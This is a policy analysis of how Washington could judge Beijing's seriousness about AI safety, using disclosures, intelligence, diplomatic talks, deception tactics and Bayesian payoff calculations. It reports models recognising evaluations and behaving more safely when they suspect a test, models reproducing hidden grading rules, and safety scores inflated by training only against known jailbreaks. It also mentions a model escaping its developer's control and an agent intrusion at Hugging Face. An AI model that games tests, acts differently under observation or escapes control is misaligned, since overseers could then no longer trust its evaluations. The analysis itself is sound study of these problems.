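SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 Chinese models, but China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested them privately. A missing disclosure is stronger evidence that a company did not test if companies that test usually publish their results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer ran serious tests for dangerous abilities. If 80% of developers that ran such tests published the results at launch, finding no published results would lower that chance to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If only 10% published, the chance would fall only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

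China is probably closer to the second case. A Chinese company that publishes a bad result could get into trouble with regulators at home or give Washington a reason for sanctions. CAICT's anonymous results suggest that even the state's own testers prefer not to name companies. In the US, California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new frontier models, so part of the difference in disclosure between American and Chinese companies reflects different laws rather than different amounts of testing.

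Other evidence counts more heavily against the companies. DeepSeek either never tried the old public jailbreak that defeated V4 Pro, or tried it and released the model anyway. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked about outside testing before release, and the experts still gave it an F for risk assessment. That grade is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's F because Z.ai could use the survey to describe unpublished work, though it may have kept some of that work private.

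The filing rules and the police findings suggest that Chinese companies test their models, but mainly for what the government checks. Nothing comparable makes them test whether those models could help users with pathogens. Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3's hacking ability shows that a company may sometimes look for severe dangers anyway, so DeepSeek or Moonshot may have done the same without announcing it.

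Beijing could, with little difficulty, make a developer's failure to publish safety results far more informative by having CAICT attach company names to its results, or by adding a published test for dangerous abilities to the filing rules. Companies would then find it harder to publish nothing without explaining why, though they could still choose which results to publish and might stage some of them.

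## What only secret collection or direct contact can reveal

A Chinese developer could train a model that gives expert advice on pathogens, learn this from its own tests, and keep both the model and the results secret. CAISI can't download unreleased weights, and Chinese rules don't require the company to publish its findings. Tests and public records also reveal little about how far companies have automated their own research, whether the state is running a secret AI project, and what China's leaders hear and believe about catastrophic risk. The United States can learn these things only by collecting secrets or talking to people who know.

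### What each kind of source could reach

Human sources are people with access to secrets who pass them to a foreign government. Intercepted communications are calls and messages that an agency such as the NSA collects. Direct contact covers official talks, visits and exchanges among scientists. Governments publish little about secret collection on Chinese AI, so the table's ratings are based on the general strengths of each kind of source.

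| What is hidden | Sources that could reach it | Reliability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Human sources; early access for outside testers | High if testers can run the model, much lower for a secondhand description | Danger to the source; the company can end the access |
| Use of AI inside companies | Intercepted communications; visits | Good on which tools engineers use, poor on how much faster they work | Many hours of translation and technical reading |
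| Suppressed test results | Human sources; exchanges among testers | High for an original document, low for a rumor about one | Few people know, so the company can trace a leak easily |
| Secret state projects | Intercepted communications; human sources | Weak for each fragment, stronger if several independent ones agree | Years of work, perhaps on a project that doesn't exist |
| What leaders hear and believe | Human sources; summits and official talks | Better on what advisers tell them than on what they believe | Extreme danger to the source; presidents' time |

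Human sources are most useful when they can supply documents. American experts could check whether the scores in a test report make sense for the model tested, which they couldn't do with someone's recollection of the test. Relying on one person's word is risky, as the US learned from Curveball, an informant who invented stories about Iraqi weapons.

Human sources in China face severe danger. Former American officials told The New York Times in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. An agency can take years to replace lost sources, and the new ones may have no access to an AI company.

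People usually don't know when a US agency is intercepting their messages, so they have less reason to tailor what they say to an American audience. But they can still brag, joke or be wrong. An engineer who writes that a model "failed the bio test" might mean that it gave dangerous answers, that it knew too little biology, or that the software crashed.

A briefing paper would show what advisers had told Xi about AI risk, but not whether he believed it. It would still help analysts interpret any failure to act. If nobody had told Xi that a leading Chinese model failed a pathogen test, his inaction would be poor evidence of indifference.

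American agencies also need their China specialists for defense, which leaves fewer of them free to study Chinese labs. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### Why secret findings are hard to use

Suppose an agency learns that a Chinese company suppressed a failed pathogen test. If only six people saw the results, the company would infer from a public accusation that one of them had probably talked. Unexplained sanctions could also expose the source if they came soon after the test. Even if nobody was caught, the company might share its next results with fewer people. And if Beijing learned of the spying, it might become less willing to cooperate.

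Keeping the finding secret protects the source, but then officials have little to show the people they need to persuade. Washington depends on the Netherlands and Japan to help keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China, but can share only part of what it knows with them. American companies would want proof that Beijing was serious before they accepted a joint slowdown. Officials could brief a few executives with security clearances, but those executives couldn't show the evidence to their engineers. After Iraq, voters also have good reason to doubt a president who asks them to trust secret intelligence about weapons.

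Officials can sometimes publish secret intelligence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration released intelligence about Russia's plans, and anyone could compare it with commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops near the border. If officials revealed that a Chinese AI lab had suppressed a test result, outsiders would have no similar public evidence to check the claim against.

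In the worked example, a team that was right 80 percent of the time was worth 6 points because the United States would propose restraint after a "serious" verdict and race after an "indifferent" one. Suppose officials can't show anyone the evidence for a "serious" verdict, so Congress and the companies refuse to accept restraint. The United States would then have to hedge after that verdict, and the team would be worth only 2.4 points. American companies, at least, would need less persuading to race, since they are already racing. Secret intelligence could therefore be easier to use when it supports racing than when it supports a deal.

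A secret tip can also lead officials to evidence they can publish. If a source reported that a released model had a dangerous ability its developer had kept quiet about, CAISI could test the weights for that ability and publish the results without mentioning the source. This works only after the developer releases the model.

### Geneva, 2024

American officials can also ask their Chinese counterparts directly. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Beforehand, a senior White House official described them as an exchange of views on technical risks with no particular deliverables, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Associated Press reported that American technology experts hoped the talks would offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking.

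The public learned mostly about each side's grievances from the first US-China AI dialogue. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, without explaining what misuse they meant. The Chinese took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks. They issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" in the Chinese account.

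MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) complicates this explanation, because it lists China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants. Those bodies employ people who know about AI models, though they may not have sent them. A diplomat from the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side.

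The delegation may therefore have lacked people who could discuss testing in detail, or it may have been under orders not to, which would suggest that Beijing cared more about chips or secrecy than about a technical exchange. The published accounts don't show which.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep the strongest models away from malicious groups. Bessent also thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he was right, China's willingness to talk is weak evidence that Beijing is serious about guardrails, since a government that was behind would want to talk even if it were indifferent to them.

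Trade negotiators now coordinate much of the AI agenda, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters. The commentary describes them as a relatively stable channel because they already meet often, and predicts that the AI talks will lean toward export controls and other trade issues. Negotiators who usually bargain over tariffs and soybean purchases may treat safety as another concession to trade, and they are unlikely to know what DeepSeek's testers found.

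Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges at trade consultations that September as "candid, in-depth and constructive." After the earlier talks in Geneva, the White House called them "candid and constructive," and Beijing called them in-depth, professional and constructive.

A few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the different names don't indicate a disagreement about scope.

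Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent expected the US and China to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a real advance on Geneva. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

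Trump and Xi met on November 19, and accounts of the meeting differ. They agreed on "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

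These accounts could all be true, since each government chooses what to publicize. But an American analyst can't treat Bessent's version as a Chinese commitment when China's account leaves it out. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The dispute over AI chips also remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

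None of these public accounts describes a Chinese test result, an unreleased model or an incident at a Chinese company. Officials may have shared more in private.

### Talks among scientists

Track 2 talks bring together experts who don't formally represent their governments. In the same month as the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese specialists held one of a series of these talks in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes that exchange as deeper than the official one and notes that the participants had close ties to their governments. Such people can explain how a ministry thinks without committing it to anything, but they may also repeat what the ministry wants Americans to hear.

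The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together prominent scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, agreed on a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement is good evidence that some eminent Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' worries, but much weaker evidence that the Politburo does. The scientists also couldn't promise that any company would respect the red lines.

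Scientists can sometimes judge each other's work better than diplomats can. Someone who has tested whether a model can help with pathogens should be able to explain how they chose the questions, who graded the answers and what went wrong. Someone who has only read about such tests would struggle after a few follow-up questions. A visiting scientist could therefore learn that a Chinese institute does serious testing, even if the host never reveals a result.

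### How much talks reveal

Skeptics argue that both governments arrive at talks with prepared positions and don't change them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China joins such talks to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. None of these motives requires China to disclose anything.

Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at meetings in July, September and November 2026, in much the same words each time. The first statement was weak evidence of seriousness, and the repetitions add almost nothing because officials can reuse the same line in every speech.

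Even a genuine agreement may reveal little about what China would concede. In 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Beijing gave up nothing it wanted, so the statement is poor evidence that it would accept limits on AI that require a sacrifice.

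Optimists can answer that diplomats' public summaries are the least informative part of any talks, and that regular meetings build knowledge that one summit can't. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge Washington and Beijing to establish regular talks before an emergency. After several meetings, American officials would know which Chinese counterparts understood the technology, which questions they always avoided, and who could get an answer from Beijing. A phone call during a crisis would then be easier to interpret.

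What Americans learn also depends on the purpose of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want a technical exchange about testing and safeguards in which nobody trades concessions. Delegates would have less reason to hold back information as a bargaining chip, so Americans might learn a good deal about China's safety posture. But they wouldn't learn whether Beijing would make a concession. To find out, American negotiators would have to offer a real mutual limit, as Chris McGuire favors, and see how Beijing responds. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments need more trust before they discuss limits.

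The incident channel could reveal things that neither kind of meeting would. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, that would be some evidence that it took the risk seriously, since an indifferent government would have less reason to admit an embarrassing failure. But silence will be hard to interpret until both countries agree on what they have to report. If Americans learned of an unreported escape, Chinese officials could say it hadn't been serious enough to report. Beijing could also ask whether American incidents met the threshold for reporting, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

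Secret collection and direct contact are most useful together. If an American agency already knew about a failed Chinese test, a Chinese official who volunteered the result would earn some trust, while one who denied it would be either lying or uninformed. The Americans couldn't reveal how they knew, but if the official disclosed the test, they could discuss it openly without endangering their source.

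## How evidence of safety can be hidden or faked

The analysts in the worked example sometimes misread Beijing, but nobody was trying to mislead them. A Chinese government that wanted the United States to slow down would have reason to look serious about safety whether it was or not. It could hide true information, which intelligence agencies call denial, or plant false information, which they call deception.

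### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A signal is something a government says or does to shape what others expect of it, and it can be easy to send. An index is a fact that observers believe is tied to what they want to know. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that indices are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Xi's statement about keeping AI under human control is a signal. The number of biologists who test DeepSeek's models, if there are any, is an index, because the company can't test whether its models help with pathogens without people who understand pathogens.

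An index can lose its value once people know others are watching it. If DeepSeek learned that Americans were counting its biologists, it could hire a few without giving them any work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability," meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

The costly signals that Glaser and Kydd rely on have a counterpart in economics. In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can distinguish good sellers from bad ones if it costs the bad ones more to send. Let *B* be what Beijing would gain if Washington believed it was serious, and let *c* be the cost of the signal to a serious or an indifferent government. The signal distinguishes the two when:

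$$c_{\text{serious}} < B < c_{\text{indifferent}}$$

A signal of safety is credible when a government that is serious about safety gains by sending it and an indifferent one loses. For example, admitting American inspectors to data centers hurts a government much more if it plans a secret training run.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment they would be embarrassed to break. CSET adds installment costs, which a government keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays up front but can recover later. Its AI examples include building test facilities (sunk), promising publicly to test models (tied hands), accounting for the use of chips in data centers (installment) and investing in models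 that are easier to interpret (reducible).

Public promises probably bind leaders less in China than in the United States, because Chinese voters can't remove a leader who breaks one and censors can limit the criticism. Foreign governments could still hold a broken promise against Beijing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a more general weakness in costly signals about AI. It examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If such AI would bring enormous gains, even an aggressive government might make large sacrifices to win trust, wait until it had the technology, and then break its word. In the formula, *B* then exceeds the cost to the indifferent government. The same reasoning applies to China, which might accept a painful pause in 2027 to break the agreement from a stronger position in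 2030.

But Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can convey information even when it is only words, because it may damage the whole relationship. A state that doesn't care much about an issue has reason to avoid that risk. By the same logic, Americans should probably believe Chinese officials who privately say that Beijing will never accept limits, since that admission, unlike a promise to cooperate, could also harm talks on trade.

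### Hiding and showing

In 1982, Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, divided deception into six tricks. Three hide something real and three show something false, according to a summary by EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project on disinformation. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Trick | How it works | How a developer or government could use it |
|---|---|---|
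| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | Leave the strongest model out of every outside test |
| Repackaging | Makes it look like something else | Record a secret training run as ordinary cloud business |
| Dazzling | Buries it in confusion | Publish hundreds of safety documents that mostly concern minor models |
| Mimicking | Copies something familiar | Found a safety institute that resembles Britain's but has no access to models |
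| Inventing | Creates something that never existed | Write up a pathogen test that nobody ran |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Loudly delay one model while using a stronger one internally |

The Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons program partly as a drug business, which required thousands of people to keep quiet. Most ways of faking evidence of AI safety would require far fewer people to keep the secret.

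| Evidence | What faking it costs | Who would have to cooperate | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A few weeks of writing | Managers and a policy team | The company releases a model that its own rules should have stopped |
| Safety institute | Salaries and offices | A ministry and the institute's directors | Staff can't name a release they changed |
| Test scores | A small amount of extra training | A few engineers, or nobody if questions leak by accident | Scores fall on new or altered questions |
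| Refusal rates | Training against known attacks | The team that trains the model | New attacks succeed |
| Delayed release | Lost sales, unless customers can already use the model | Managers and sometimes regulators | Records show that the model wasn't ready |
| Computing power for safety | Almost nothing if the company only relabels other work | Managers and the engineers who schedule the chips | Chip records show what the work was |

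The last row covers a kind of claim that sounds concrete but is very hard to check. Suppose a company with 50,000 chips announced that it used a tenth of them for safety research. At $2 per chip-hour, actually doing this would cost about $88 million a year. But much of the training that makes a model follow instructions also makes it safer, so the company could count ordinary product work as safety research without making a strictly false claim.

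### Inflated scores

The training data of several Chinese models included answers to the tests that outsiders use to judge them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents this in base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of this was in the prompt.

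Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the reference solutions. It copied one problem including the misspelling "examble." It also reproduced 85 percent of a science test and 80 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers recalculated the average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

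| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model fell from first to last after the adjustment. The adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. All four developers are Chinese, so the comparison can't show whether American base models are less contaminated. It also doesn't establish that Baidu cheated, because copies of public tests circulate online and a company that collects training data carelessly can pick them up by accident. DeepSeek's low figure shows that a Chinese developer can mostly avoid this contamination.

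The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from later training. On a test called Terminal-Bench, the model wrote out grading rules that weren't in its instructions in 23 percent of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When testers changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the model, asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, listed the exact vocal ranges that only the hidden test specified.

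Inflating a benchmark score takes little extra training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks averaged 53 percent on them, compared with 42 percent for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. On two of the benchmarks, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million examples. The problem isn't new. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5 models did remarkably well on a common mathematics test even when given only part of each question.

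These are all tests of ability, so inflated scores would make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. That could make American officials more afraid of slowing down. A developer could also inflate a safety score this way, by training a model to refuse the exact requests that testers use. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried but did worse against new ones. A company would get that result if it had studied only the public attacks, but also if it had worked honestly on defense and hadn't finished.

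A developer may also want a model to look weaker than it is. China's proposed export controls target top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A company hoping to license its best model abroad might therefore want it to rank lower.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can also appear safer than it is without help from its developer, because many models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American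 level within a few months (described in Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. *SayDo* nevertheless reported no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but took the dangerous action anyway.

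### Limits on what outsiders can test

An evaluator can hide a result simply by leaving out a name. CAICT's anonymous results are a documented example, though all of them may be true.

China's commerce ministry also led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source said officials had also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law. If the offense covered internal test reports, revealing a failed test would become much more dangerous for employees.

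A formal proposal followed on October 16. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The account also said that companies could carry on selling as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*), so Chinese models remain available abroad, at least for now.

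If Beijing cut off access to the best weights, CAISI might still be able to test a model through the company's online service, but it couldn't be sure the company used the same model internally.

The proposal is poor evidence of Beijing's motives. One reason the ministry gave for it was the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. A government that took this danger seriously would want to keep such a system away from criminals, but one indifferent to it might write the same rule to keep the system away from American competitors.

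### Safety that exists only in public

Other tricks are possible, but the public evidence doesn't show that Chinese developers use them. A company could release a model with strong safeguards and give its own engineers a version without them. There can be a legitimate reason for this, since defenders need models that will discuss attacks, but it becomes deceptive if the company tells regulators or foreign governments that the internal version is equally restricted. Testing only the public weights wouldn't reveal the deception, though every engineer who used the internal version would know that it was less restricted.

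A company could also present a delay it was forced into as a safety precaution. American limits on chips and distillation are delaying Chinese flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If Z.ai announced that it was holding the model back for safety tests, outsiders would need to know whether the model had otherwise been ready for release to judge that claim.

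A government could keep a safety institute for show without asking anyone there to lie. If Singer and colleagues are right that CnAISDA's experts are sincere and its backers care about status, a visiting American scientist could trust the experts but shouldn't conclude much about the Politburo from that. The visitor would learn more by asking whether the institute can test models before release and whether a company has ever changed its plans because of a test result.

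### Deception in the worked example

The team in the worked example is right 80 percent of the time, and its work is worth 6 points. Suppose an indifferent Beijing finds out what the team looks for and hides half the telltale signs. The team then recognizes an indifferent government only 40 percent of the time, down from 80, and wrongly reports "serious" the other 60 percent. It still recognizes a serious government 80 percent of the time, because a serious government hides nothing.

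The chance of a "serious" verdict, and the chance that it is correct, become:

$$P(\text{“serious”}) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

$$P(\text{serious} \mid \text{“serious”}) = \frac{0.32}{0.68} \approx 0.47$$

For an "indifferent" verdict:

$$P(\text{“indifferent”}) = 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.32$$

$$P(\text{serious} \mid \text{“indifferent”}) = \frac{0.08}{0.32} = 0.25$$

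Restraint is the best choice only above 0.625, so a "serious" verdict no longer justifies it. At 0.25, racing and hedging both score 55, so an "indifferent" verdict is no reason to stop hedging. The United States would therefore do just as well to hedge whatever the team reported. Its expected payoff is 0.68 × 59.4 + 0.32 × 55 = 58, the same as without a team, so the team adds no value.

That result assumes that American officials know about the deception and allow for it. If they keep trusting the team, they will propose restraint after every "serious" verdict, including the many false ones. Their expected payoff then falls to 49.6, 8.4 points lower than if they had never hired the team.

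| Share of signs an indifferent Beijing hides | Chance of false reassurance | Team's value if officials allow for it | Team's value if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 15% | 32% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 0 | −8.4 |

Hiding 15 percent of the signs removes most of the team's value, because a "serious" verdict is then too doubtful to justify restraint. The remaining value comes from "indifferent" verdicts.

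A serious government might hide its work too. Detailed results from pathogen tests could help someone make a pathogen, and a published failure could embarrass a national champion. Some officials may also not want to admit that Western warnings influenced them. Suppose a serious Beijing hides half the signs of its seriousness and an indifferent one hides nothing. The chance that Beijing is serious is then 0.16 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.57, after a "serious" verdict and 0.24 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.33, after an "indifferent" one. Hedging is best after either verdict, so the team is again worth nothing. Secrecy can therefore deprive Beijing of a deal it would have liked.

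### Making deception harder

One remedy is to use indicators that Beijing can't fake all at once. Suppose a second team, also right 80 percent of the time, uses evidence that China can't manipulate. Together, the two teams would be worth 6.5 points, even though deception had made the original team worthless by itself. If Beijing had instead hidden half the signs from each team separately, they would be worth only 0.5 together. And if one ministry controlled everything both teams looked at, a single order could fool them both. A published framework, a safety institute's report and a minister's speech may amount to one indicator, while a test of downloaded weights and an intercepted message come from separate sources.

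A sacrifice is useful evidence as long as an indifferent government would be unlikely to make it. The large sacrifice described earlier raised the chance that Beijing was serious from 0.4 to 0.8, assuming an indifferent government would make it with probability 0.1. If the reward for being believed were large enough to raise that probability to 0.3, the chance that Beijing was serious would rise only to 0.57, and hedging would still be best. The sacrifice justifies restraint only if the probability that an indifferent government would make it is below 0.24. Washington can lower this probability by offering a modest first deal, which would give an indifferent government less to gain from faking than a deal that halted American development at once.

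Surprise makes tests and inspections harder to prepare for. On MaxxBench, testers make small changes to familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84 percent of the original tasks and 68 percent of the altered ones. Inspectors could also use surprise. Suppose China had 20 large data centers and one of them was running a forbidden training job. Inspectors who visited five at random every three months, without warning, would have a 25 percent chance of visiting the right one each time and about a 68 percent chance over a year. If they had to announce their visits a week ahead, the operators could pause the job before they arrived.

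### When silence is evidence

Analysts who know these tricks can make the opposite mistake and treat missing evidence as proof of deceit, as American agencies came close to doing over Iraq. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China has a secret AGI project, and that a search would find signs of a real one 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.9), or about 7 percent. The drop is small because the search was weak, but finding nothing still makes a secret project slightly less likely.

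The error is easy to make because decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, a tendency listed in adambrown.info's *Hypotheses on misperception*, a summary of a 1968 article by Jervis. Jervis also thought that people can hold on to their views more easily when contrary evidence arrives piece by piece, because they can explain each piece away. An agency could therefore review all the evidence against its main view together every few months.

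Silence is evidence of secrecy when an open program would have produced some public information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. China's output of frontier safety papers has been rising. If the scientists who write them all stopped publishing within a few months of each other, American analysts would have good reason to investigate what they were working on.

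## Which observations would most change the best US strategy

In the worked example, the chance that Beijing is serious starts at 0.4. New evidence changes the best US choice only if it pushes that chance above 0.625, where the United States should propose restraint, or below 0.25, where it should race. Most of what Americans read about Chinese AI is too weak to do either. A few possible observations would be strong enough, but none were in the public record in early December 2026.

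### The calculation in odds

The odds that Beijing is serious are the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't. A chance of 0.4 gives odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2 to 3. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication by the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{indifferent})}$$

A chance of 0.625 means odds of 5 to 3, and a chance of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. Dividing each by the starting odds gives the ratio that would bring the United States to that threshold:

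$$\text{restraint: } \frac{5/3}{2/3} = 2.5 \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1/3}{2/3} = 0.5$$

An observation therefore justifies restraint only if it is more than 2.5 times as likely when Beijing is serious as when it is indifferent. It justifies racing only if it is less than half as likely when Beijing is serious as when it is indifferent. Officials who start from other estimates need different evidence.

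| Starting chance that Beijing is serious | Ratio needed for restraint | Ratio needed for racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

Evidence is worth a lot only when it moves the probability well past a threshold. For example, an official who starts at 0.6 would switch to restraint after a single speech of the kind discussed earlier, which had a ratio of about 1.1. But the official would gain almost nothing by switching, because restraint would score 62.8 and hedging 62.6.

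Ratios from independent observations multiply. Two observations, each with a ratio of 1.6, would together give 2.56, just enough for restraint, though neither would be enough alone.

### Ranking the candidates

An observation with a huge ratio is still worth little if it will probably never happen, or if Washington would never hear of it. Let *a* be the chance that a serious Beijing does something and Washington finds out, and *b* the same chance for an indifferent Beijing. Switching from hedging to restraint gains 30 points if Beijing is serious and loses 50 if it isn't. Switching to racing loses 30 and gains 10. Before anyone knows whether the observation will occur, it is worth:

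$$\text{for restraint: } 0.4 \times 30a - 0.6 \times 50b = 12a - 30b$$

$$\text{for racing: } 0.6 \times 10b - 0.4 \times 30a = 6b - 12a$$

If the result is negative, the United States would ignore the observation, so its value is zero. A perfect sign of seriousness would be worth 12 points and a perfect sign of indifference only 6, because hedging does nearly as well as racing if Beijing is indifferent. With these payoffs, Washington has more to gain from looking for signs of seriousness.

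The percentages below are illustrative and cover the next two years. "Warning time" is how early Washington would receive the observation, relative to when it would need to act.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it if serious / indifferent | Ratio | Value in points | Cost of faking or hiding it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China accepts inspection of its data centers | 40% / 4% | 10 | 3.6 | Very high to fake | Months, while the two sides negotiate |
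| Officials halt a leading training run or release over safety | 20% / 4% | 5 | 1.2 | High to fake, unless the model wasn't ready | Weeks for a release, longer for a training run |
| Binding tests for catastrophic risk, with a recorded refusal | 20% / 5% | 4 | 0.9 | Low for the rule, high for the refusal | A year or more from the rule's first draft |
| Officials stop dangerous open weights for safety reasons | 30% / 10% | 3 | 0.6 | Moderate, since closed models can earn more | None for weights already released |
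| A concentrated secret state project | 5% / 15% | 0.33 | 0.3 | High to hide if it needs new buildings | A year or more if construction is visible |
| Officials suppress a warning and let the model go ahead | 1% / 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Low to hide | Little, if the model is already in use |
| Automated AI research without oversight | 10% / 20% | 0.5 | 0 | Very low to hide | Perhaps only weeks |

The first row assumes that the United States has offered to accept inspection too. The values can't be added up, because one event could appear in several rows.

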